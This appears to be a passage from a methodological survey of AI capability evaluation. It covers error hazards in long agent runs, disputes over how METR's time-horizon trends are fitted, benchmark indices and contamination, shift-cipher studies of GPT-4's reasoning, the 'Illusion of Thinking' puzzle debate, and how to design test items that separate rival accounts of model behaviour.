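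Other step records show that a single hazard can combine several different processes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports 20 runs in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time without extended reasoning. For each record, it had to update a counter, add two numbers, copy some text and flag any code it had already seen. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors on the current record's code and sum stayed fairly steady. However, the hazard for errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the runs to 0.011 in the second.

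That rise could come from the task's design rather than from the model getting worse. Codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps were harder to recognise, and they could appear only later in the task. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more repeats in the second half than in the first. But it flagged new codes as repeats more often, once in 3,860 chances in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. By then it had seen more codes and had a longer conversation to search, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

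Serval also tested whether the model would correct a mistake in its earlier answers. Around step 100, the experimenter added 10 to the counter in one of those answers. In all 20 runs, the model carried on counting from the wrong number. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually after one step. A model that counts from its previous answer can therefore be correct for hundreds of steps and still never recover from a single error.

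A model can fit the lengths of runs well without revealing behaviour like this. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent as moving between a small number of states with fixed probabilities until it succeeds or fails. A statistical test of run lengths didn't reject the fitted model for any of seven agent frameworks. But a process in which earlier errors cause later ones could produce similar run lengths, so the test is weak evidence that an agent's history doesn't matter.

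Newer models still carry errors from one stage to the next. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorts the errors in long data analyses by type. Errors specific to long tasks ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The most common kind was an otherwise correct step that used a wrong earlier result. This differs from self-conditioning, because a model can reuse a wrong number without becoming more likely to make new mistakes.

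Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task in Toolathlon, looking for a turning point. For each task, Lee identified the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families. Successful and failed runs matched this set about equally well in the first half, and a clear gap appeared only in the last quarter. After a call to a tool outside the set, the chance that the next call was also outside it was 22.7 percentage points higher.

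Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which each unusual call makes the next more likely. Runs of the same model on the same task differ only by chance, so neither ability nor task difficulty explains the gap. But while Sinha and colleagues assigned errors at random, nobody assigned the unusual calls that way, so the calls may be a symptom of the failure and not its cause. For example, an agent that has misread a file may call several unusual tools while trying to recover.

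Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the least typical tool use when they are three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting can help even if unusual tool calls only predict failure and don't cause it, but it doesn't help with tasks that the agent would fail every time.

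## What trends over time can and cannot show

To follow progress from one system to the next, researchers plot scores against release dates and extend the line. The arithmetic test shows that such a line reveals little about why scores rose. If three successive systems scored 41, 52 and 60, they could be recallers that had stored 41%, 52% and 60% of the pool, or calculators that got each step right with probability 0.837, 0.877 and 0.903. The forecast for the next test from this pool would be the same in both cases, but only the calculators would have become better at problems outside it.

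Even the shape of the line can be hard to establish.

### Four growth curves for the same data

Moss fitted METR's results with an item response model in which each AI model's ability depends on its release date. Ability is on a logarithmic scale of human time, so a straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially. Moss tried this and three other shapes:

| Growth of ability | Mean date of a one-month horizon | Mean date of a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
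|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached | None |

Moss took the 125-year threshold from AI Futures, a forecasting group that links it to the automation of coding. The horizon doubles every 4.3 months on the straight line and at ever shorter intervals on the quadratic.

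The four shapes fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, and by about three when Moss added METR's older results. With the older models included, the trend had a kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from Moss's starting assumption.

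Predicting a single left-out task result can be a weak test of a growth curve, because the AI model's many other results still determine its estimated ability and the curve adds little to the prediction. Leaving out whole models, especially the newest, would be a stricter test.

METR has thousands of task results, but each AI model supplies only one point on the trend. Let r be the real scatter of models around the trend, and m the error in measuring each model's ability. The total scatter s is then given by s² = r² + m². More tasks reduce m but leave r unchanged. If n models come out evenly over T years, and the analyst fits a quadratic, the standard error of its curvature is about

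13.4 × s / (√n × T²).

In an invented example, 15 models come out over two years, and r and m are both half a doubling. Changing the curvature by one standard error then moves the forecast for five years after the last release by about 22 doublings. Unlimited tasks would reduce that shift only to about 15 doublings. Two more years of releases at the same rate, measured with the original tasks, would reduce it to about five.

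More releases would eventually settle the shape of past growth, but two curves that match on every past date can still diverge later. Any forecast therefore needs an assumption about what drives progress and whether it will continue. Kwa gives an example from AI Futures' forecasting model in his January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons. Changing one parameter, which sets how quickly the growth of horizons speeds up, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Kwa writes that there is little data on the parameter's value.

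### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Moss distinguishes two ways to define an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a task chosen at random.

The two definitions differ at 80% because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty at a given length, but half the tasks of that length are three units easier on the logistic scale and half are three units harder. The model succeeds on 99% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. At 50% the definitions agree, because the corresponding rates are 95% and 5%, which average 50%.

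Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds, while METR reported 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon, and that its 80% figures were about ten times too high for practical purposes.

Kwa replied under Moss's post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, without averaging difficulty at each length. Hidden difficulty therefore makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon. For the newest model in Moss's graph, METR's figure was 42 minutes, compared with about 110 for Moss's typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure was typical, but doubted that it was marginal.

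Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. But his model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human completion times are estimates. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that takes four, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Moss's model treats such errors as hidden difficulty, whereas Barry handled tasks with estimated times separately. Moss found this explanation plausible and said that current 80% horizons depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

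This dispute affects forecasts less than the choice of growth curve does. Using the marginal definition moves the forecast date for a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030 on the straight line, and from February 2028 to January 2029 on the quadratic.

### Errors that bend the end of the line

An error that affects all models equally moves a trend up or down without changing its shape. Errors that grow with ability can look like acceleration, and METR's suite is prone to them because it has few very long tasks. According to Barry's March 2026 note, no task is longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the suite could measure.

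For example, METR removed a penalty on steep curves that month. The penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend over time too steep. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Noise in the human times probably has a similar effect. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers on an exam include many who were lucky. To estimate this bias, Barry added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40% but made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. Barry stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. A simpler check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

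A 40% reduction equals only about three months of progress if horizons double every 4.3 months. It matters more for the curvature of the trend, because it applies only to the last few points. In his January note, Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who points out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, so systematic errors in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa considers the long-run doubling time less vulnerable to such errors, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

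Barry still thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, a range the best models crossed in 2025.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same scores

The blog post also recovers METR's exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope, without the results on individual tasks. A METR employee replied that curves other than the logistic also give an exponential trend. He thinks the trend arises because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

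A simplified case shows why. Let the task lengths run from a to b, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and let a model pass every task shorter than its horizon h and fail the rest. Its score is

score = log(h/a) / log(b/a),

so its horizon is

h = a × (b/a)^score.

If b is ten doublings above a, the horizon doubles with every 10-point rise in score. A score that rises by 30 points a year plots as a straight line, while the same results plotted as horizons form an exponential curve that doubles every four months.

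People therefore disagree about which vertical axis shows the real pace of progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. On its main example, a set of 300 mathematics problems called FrontierMath, a jump of 20 percentage points could mean that mathematical ability is improving faster, or that a model has learned one skill needed for 60 similar problems. The post has fewer objections to time horizons, which at least measure something outside the test.

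Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, rejects both axes as measures of capability in general. Lewis points out that if horizons double every six months, the last seven months have added more hours than all previous progress combined. Few people would say AI improved more in those seven months than in its whole earlier history.

This objection doesn't count against using the horizon to measure how long a task an AI can do, since hours are a good unit for that. But anyone who claims that progress is accelerating has to say which quantity they mean, because the same item records can show steady growth measured in doublings and accelerating growth measured in hours.

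### An index built from averages

Individual benchmarks usually become too easy within a few years, so a long series has to combine several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. The method uses the formula of the two-parameter item response model, but treats each benchmark as a single item. They fitted a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the scale's zero point and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The method can compare two models that share no benchmarks if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

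The distances between models on a capability scale depend on the curve assumed to relate capability to scores. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% takes as much added capability as going from 88% to 98%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain takes almost four times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both curves, which fitted almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. The choice matters less where several benchmarks overlap, because a model near the top of one test may be in the middle of another. But if each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models.

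Using averages also makes the results depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks, a problem Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit gives its questions about twice as much weight, even though there is no new data. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 2 and its vision score implies 1. With equal slopes and weights, a simple average gives 1.5. Splitting the coding benchmark in two raises this to 1.67. The split would not affect a statistical model fitted to individual questions, because the questions and answers would be the same.

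The mix of benchmarks in an index can affect its trend even if nobody deliberately splits a benchmark. If researchers publish many new coding tests just as developers concentrate on coding, the index will rise faster than it would with a fixed mix of tests. The records already contain signs of specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding.

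### Two indices that speed up together

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models and found that the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year at a break in April 2024. They noted that this 1.95-fold acceleration was consistent with METR's finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold acceleration.

This is arguably corroboration. The index covers subjects from mathematics to games and estimates capability without using human times or release dates. METR's suite consists mostly of software and research tasks. A general improvement in AI models should appear in both, and a flaw in METR's human times would not affect the index.

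Lewis suggests that the two measures may instead share an artefact. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models moved from the first set to the second at about the time the trend steepened. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will look faster once models reach them. For example, if ability rises by one unit a year, and the slope that measures this separation is 0.5 on the short tasks and 1 on the long ones, an analyst who assumes a slope of 0.75 throughout will estimate progress at 0.67 units a year on the short tasks and 1.33 on the long ones. Progress will appear to double in speed even though its true rate is constant.

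The Epoch index may have a similar join between its older and newer benchmarks. Many of the newer ones test reasoning, and they appeared at around the same time as models trained to reason at length before answering. Lewis argues that the trends in both measures may have changed slope because researchers began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

This explanation is possible but unproven, as Lewis concedes. The index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so it may have corrected for the sharper tests and measured a real acceleration. Older benchmarks may also have shallow fitted slopes only because most of the models tested on them scored near the ceiling.

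The matching numbers also corroborate each other less than they seem to. Ho and colleagues' method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, and the acceleration in the real data fell just short of their threshold of a doubling. The index predicts the logarithm of METR's horizons well (R² = 0.85), but any two measures that rise over the same years will be strongly correlated. Many of the same AI models appear in both series, so a few strong releases could steepen both trends.

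Item records would allow a better test. Researchers could give models from before and after 2024 the same questions, estimate a slope for each question, and check whether growth in ability still accelerates. If the acceleration disappeared, the change of tests would be the likely cause. If it remained, Lewis's explanation would be much less plausible, though the result would still depend on the assumed curve.

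### Three explanations of a rising average

Jiang and colleagues compared the MMLU scores of 66 models from before November 2023 with the MMLU-Pro scores of 72 models from after June 2024. MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU designed to be harder, but the newer models still scored much higher. Jiang and colleagues argue that the averages can't show whether the models had become more able, had been trained on the questions, or were taking a test that had become too easy to measure them.

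An invented test shows which records would help. Half of its questions were public before the newer model's training and half have stayed private, and each half contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions. An older model gets 80% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, for an average of 60%. The newer model scores 70% under all three explanations:

| Explanation | Public, easy | Public, hard | Private, easy | Private, hard |
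|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Exposure to the public questions | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Saturation of the easy questions | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |

Saturation doesn't rule out greater ability, since the newer model did improve on the easy questions. But the average can't rise further without progress on the hard questions, and so far there has been none.

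To make this comparison, researchers need each question's difficulty, its publication date and the date the model's training data ended. They also need the full responses, which may reproduce a published solution or repeat an error in the answer key. The private questions and any new versions of old tests have to match the public questions in subject and difficulty.

Jiang and colleagues' records support saturation as part of the explanation, because a substantial share of the MMLU-Pro questions were very easy for the newer models. Their comparison can't isolate the other causes, since both the models and the questions changed. Running both groups of models on both benchmarks would separate the effects of these two changes.

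Ho and colleagues looked for the effects of exposure without using item records. They made one set of capability estimates from benchmarks that leading AI developers report and another from benchmarks that those developers don't report. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. This is some evidence against a large average effect, but whether a developer reports a benchmark is only a rough guide to whether its models trained on the questions.

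METR's records allow a more direct check, because about 15% of its tasks are public. When Barry left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The records show that this drop came mainly from a few public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%.

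Exposure to the public tasks would explain this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Another possible explanation is that the RE-Bench tasks all involve optimisation, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at it. Since every RE-Bench task in the suite is public, these results can't separate exposure from skill at optimisation, but results on private optimisation tasks of similar length could.

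## Reading a mechanism from which items are missed

A tester can work out what each account of how a system works predicts for items with different features, then compare those predictions with the item-level records. Comparing Opus 4.6's results on public and private optimisation tasks would be one example of this method.

Logistic regression, which METR uses with human time as the only feature, can handle several features at once. The x in the logistic curve becomes

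x = b₀ + b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2) + …

Each coefficient (b₁, b₂ and so on) measures how success changes with one feature while the other features stay the same. If the coefficient for the number of steps is −0.2, each extra step multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

### Decoding shift ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) chose this task in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* because the most common shift is also one of the hardest to calculate. That shift is 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. Decoding it takes 13 steps per letter, more than any other shift, because larger shifts take fewer steps to decode by going forward. A shift of 25, for example, takes one step forward.

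Four accounts of how a language model decodes a word predict different patterns. The figures for error-prone calculation assume a seven-letter word and a 99% chance of getting each step right:

| Account | Accuracy across shifts | Common words compared with nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 100% everywhere | No difference |
| Error-prone calculation | 93% at shift 1, 43% at 12, 40% at 13, 93% at 25 | No difference |
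| Recall of common shifts | High at 13, lower at rare shifts | No difference |
| Reliance on likely text | The same everywhere | Much higher for common words |

Prabhakar and colleagues built seven-letter strings and sorted them into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned to them. The groups ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 items, and ran similar tests on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B.

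When GPT-4 had to answer without showing any working, it scored zero at most shifts. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had reported a similar pattern, with GPT-4 scoring at least 50% at shifts 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the web, and below 3% at all the others. This pattern is close to what we would expect if GPT-4 relied purely on recall.

A prompt that demonstrated decoding one letter at a time raised GPT-4's average accuracy to 32% and changed the pattern. Accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12, jumped at 13, and rose again towards 25. GPT-4 decoded common words much more accurately than nonsense. At shift 13, it decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable.

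Besides two control features, the regression included the number of steps, the shift's frequency on the web and the probability of the answer. These three had effects in the predicted direction, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the same 500 strings appeared at every shift, so the results weren't independent. But the patterns were also visible in the plotted accuracies, and the other two models showed similar trends.

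The results rule out exact calculation, although GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the model's reasoning was real but noisy, and that memorisation and the probability of the answer also influenced it.

### What the working adds

The evidence for recall depends mostly on shift 13. As Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge, shifts such as 1 are both common and easy, so success on them fits recall and calculation equally well. But accuracy could also peak at shift 13 without any recall. Moving 13 places forward gives the same letter as moving 13 back, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer.

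The wrong letters show that GPT-4 did confuse the two directions. To decode U at a shift of 20, it can go back 20 places or forward 6, and either gives A. If it goes back 6 by mistake, it gets O. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4's letters clustered around the right answer and around the letter this mistake would give.

The working also helps to explain the peak. These are the results for 100 strings in each row:

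| | Working correct | Final answer correct | Correct answer after wrong working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Common words, shift 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Nonsense, shift 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Nonsense, shift 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4's working was worse at shift 13 than at shift 4, but its answers were better. Confusing the directions affects the working, so it can't easily explain an advantage that appears only in the answers. The nonsense strings provide the clearest evidence of recall, because GPT-4 couldn't correct them by guessing a likely word. It still reached the right answer after wrong working 19 times at shift 13, but only once at shift 4.

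The same table supports the account based on likely text. A model that writes S, T, A, Z in its working may still answer STAY, which is right if the Z was a mistake and wrong if the answer was STAZ. At shift 4, GPT-4 corrected 34 common words this way but gave wrong final answers for 14 of the 21 nonsense strings it had worked out correctly.

### Tests on reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that a preview version still decoded 92% of the most probable answers and 47% of the least probable. It did about equally well at shifts 12 and 13 when the answer was probable, but better at 13 when it wasn't. In a test where its accuracy at the two shifts was nearly identical, it used far more reasoning tokens at shift 12 than at 13. When scores are close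 to 100%, the number of reasoning tokens can therefore show a difference that accuracy doesn't.

Later cipher tests are less informative about mechanisms. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, on 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. At a shift of 3, it decoded all the English texts and 28% of the nonsense ones. They suggest that the model had memorised the coded forms of English words. But English words are also more probable than nonsense words, so a preference for likely answers would produce the same gap.

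*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, on the cipher task. With a plain prompt, o3-mini scored between 94% and 98% over all 25 shifts, depending on its reasoning effort. The test used only strings from the most probable group, so the scores can't show whether o3-mini still does worse on nonsense. Finding out would require harder strings that bring its accuracy well below 100%.

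In the same experiment, o3-mini's score at the highest effort setting fell from 98% to 25% when a different prompt told it to choose a strategy first. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format, but someone who saw only the marks might have concluded that the model couldn't decode the cipher.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, researchers disagreed about a similar problem on a larger scale. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's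 agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

The models had to list every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Around that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to larger puzzles.

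Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiment's design had caused much of the collapse. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the researchers had marked models as failing on such puzzles. A Hanoi solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, more than the 64,000 the models could write. In someone else's rerun, a response broke off, explaining that the pattern continued and the list would be too long.

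Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could express the method compactly, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because Tower of Hanoi programs are standard teaching examples.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. On Hanoi, it began at seven or eight disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. On River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

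Lawsen noticed that the collapse came well before the limits, and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. The wrong answers are evidence against this as the main explanation. If a model only cut a correct list short, every move before the cut would be correct, but with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Small slips could also add up over a long solution. Suppose a model has a constant 1% chance of a wrong move:

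| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Accuracy appears to collapse when plotted against the number of disks, even though the hazard stays constant. The sharp fall is therefore weak evidence of a sudden limit on reasoning.

The positions of the first errors are more informative. If half of the eight-disk attempts go wrong by move 45, and every move is equally likely to be wrong, the chance of an error is about 1.5% per move. The model would then solve only about 62% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. The chance of a wrong move must therefore depend on the size of the puzzle or on how far the model has got.

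Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but calculation errors remain possible because the most probable token can itself be wrong. Prabhakar and colleagues made the same point about GPT-4's cipher errors, which always picking the most probable token reduced but didn't eliminate.

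*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the Hanoi test to check the effect of the output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position it had reached. In ten attempts at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Output limits therefore can't explain this model's failures, but errors could accumulate across the requests because it had to get the whole sequence right.

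In another test, two copies of the model took turns. These pairs did worse, but in most attempts they made no illegal moves and instead moved disks back and forth without ever finishing. A score of zero would not distinguish this failure from breaking the rules.

Gemini reliably solved solvable versions of River Crossing with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The 100-pair puzzle takes nearly 200 crossings, but it is easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across. Puzzle size is a poor measure of difficulty, so a fall in accuracy on larger puzzles doesn't by itself show how many steps a model can manage.

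The dispute didn't settle why models can make 100 correct Hanoi moves but fail at puzzles that need far fewer. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in the training data. Lawsen points out that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, whereas some of the other puzzles require a search. Both explanations fit the results, and neither side measured how often the puzzles appear in training data.

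Output limits still complicate such experiments. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests 12 models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to see how accuracy falls as tasks get deeper. It capped visible answers at 8,192 tokens, which it acknowledges may have caused some of the decline on the deepest tasks. The researchers didn't record how often each model hit the cap, so the size of this effect is unknown.

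### Why longer runs both fail and succeed more often

A feature can also predict failure only because it is correlated with something else. Earlier studies of coding agents found that failed runs take more steps than successful ones, which might suggest that agents fail by getting lost. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) checked this using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, all real bugs in Python projects.

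Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. The successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two agents each make 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones:

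| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 30 steps, 95% solved | 60 steps, 50% solved |
| Hasty agent | 20 steps, 80% solved | 50 steps, 20% solved |

The careful agent's failures average 57 steps and its successes 40, because most of its failures are on hard tasks. The hasty agent's failures are also longer, averaging 44 steps to its successes' 26. But across all runs on hard tasks, successes average 57 steps and failures 54, because more of the successes come from the careful agent. Successes are also longer on easy tasks, averaging 25 steps to failures' 22. In this example, the length of a run does not itself affect whether it succeeds.

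The real data are probably similar, since all 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks. Comparing runs on the same task removes differences in difficulty but introduces differences between agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore treat length as an ambiguous signal. Lee compared successes and failures by the same agent on the same Toolathlon task, but Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't do this because they had only one run per agent on each task. Even with such a comparison, extra steps could be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, like the unusual tool calls in Lee's data.

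Mehtiyev and Assunção found stronger patterns in how agents used their steps. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did those that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). But a stronger language model may improve both an agent's habits and its solutions, so these correlations don't show that the habits themselves helped. One agent solved 78% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on testing.

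Every agent failed the same twelve tasks, although each task required changing no more than ten lines in a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these tasks with 25 similarly small ones that every agent had solved. Five of 90 features differed significantly between the two groups at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The strongest difference was in the number of failing tests a solution had to fix, which averaged 2.4 for the unsolved tasks and 1.2 for the solved ones.

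In all 12 failed solutions, the best agent had found the right file. Mehtiyev and Assunção judged that in ten of them it had changed the wrong part of the program's design, often by treating a symptom. One bug doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four files that control the display, but the correct solution was a three-line change to the code that saves the figure. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on their interpretation of a few runs. The tests may also have been too narrow to accept other valid solutions.

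### Features that vary together

Sometimes no amount of data can separate two features. Suppose feature 2 is always twice feature 1. Their combined effect is then

b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (2 × feature 1) = (b₁ + 2b₂) × (feature 1).

The results identify b₁ + 2b₂ but neither coefficient separately. If the features have a correlation r below 1, the results identify both coefficients, but estimating either one takes roughly 1/(1 − r²) times as many items as it would with uncorrelated features. That is about five times as many when r is 0.9 and 50 times when r is 0.99. Testers can avoid the problem by building items in which the features vary separately, provided they have thought of the right features.

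A regression also can't show how many processes a system uses. GPT-4 might recall some coded words and calculate others, or it might combine recall and calculation on every word. It might also use a single process that picks the most probable answer given the coded word, the shift and its own working. Any of these could make success depend on the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer.

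A flexible account can fit many patterns of errors across item features, just as it can fit many total scores. If an analyst may assume any training frequency for each of the 25 shifts, recall can explain any pattern of errors. Prabhakar and colleagues avoided this problem by using frequencies that researchers had already counted in a large collection of web text, although they had to assume that GPT-4's training data were similar.

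The o1 results are a weaker test of McCoy and colleagues' explanation, which attributes a model's behaviour to what its developers trained it to do. They expected that training on next-word prediction might leave o1 sensitive to how probable a text is, and that training on reasoning might reduce this sensitivity. Their explanation could therefore fit a large effect, a small one or none. A sharper test would predict the size of the effect from the amount of each kind of training, but OpenAI has not published those amounts for o1.

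## Test items designed to separate rival accounts

A tester can write new items on which rival accounts predict different answers, instead of searching existing items for patterns. A handful of these new items can provide more evidence about which account is right than thousands of ordinary ones.

In one kind of test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The doctor visited the lawyer on Monday" implies "The doctor visited the lawyer", but not "The lawyer visited the doctor". One account is that the model works out who visited whom. Another is that it takes a shortcut and answers yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. Both accounts predict a yes for "The doctor visited the lawyer", so only "The lawyer visited the doctor" can help us choose between them.

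### How much an item is worth

When an experiment is meant to choose between models, statisticians often rate it by its expected information, also called mutual information. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) describes this as the most popular criterion for the purpose and cites Box and Hill (1967) for it.

Suppose the tester considers accounts A and B equally likely. They give an answer x the probabilities P_A(x) and P_B(x), and the average of the two, P_M(x), is the tester's own forecast. The expected information from the item is

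I = ½ × D(P_A‖P_M) + ½ × D(P_B‖P_M),

where D is relative entropy, as before. I is zero if the accounts make the same prediction. If the answer is certain to settle the question, I is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is all the uncertainty there is between two equally likely accounts.

The success rates in this example are invented. The last column gives the number of items needed to reach expected odds of 100 to 1. This number depends slightly on which account is true.

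| Item | Success if the model uses the shortcut | Success if it uses grammar | Expected information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 86% | 0.0004 nats | 2,900 to 3,000 |
| Shortcut gives the right answer | 98% | 95% | 0.003 nats | 280 to 380 |
| Shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 90% | 0.43 nats | 2 or 3 |

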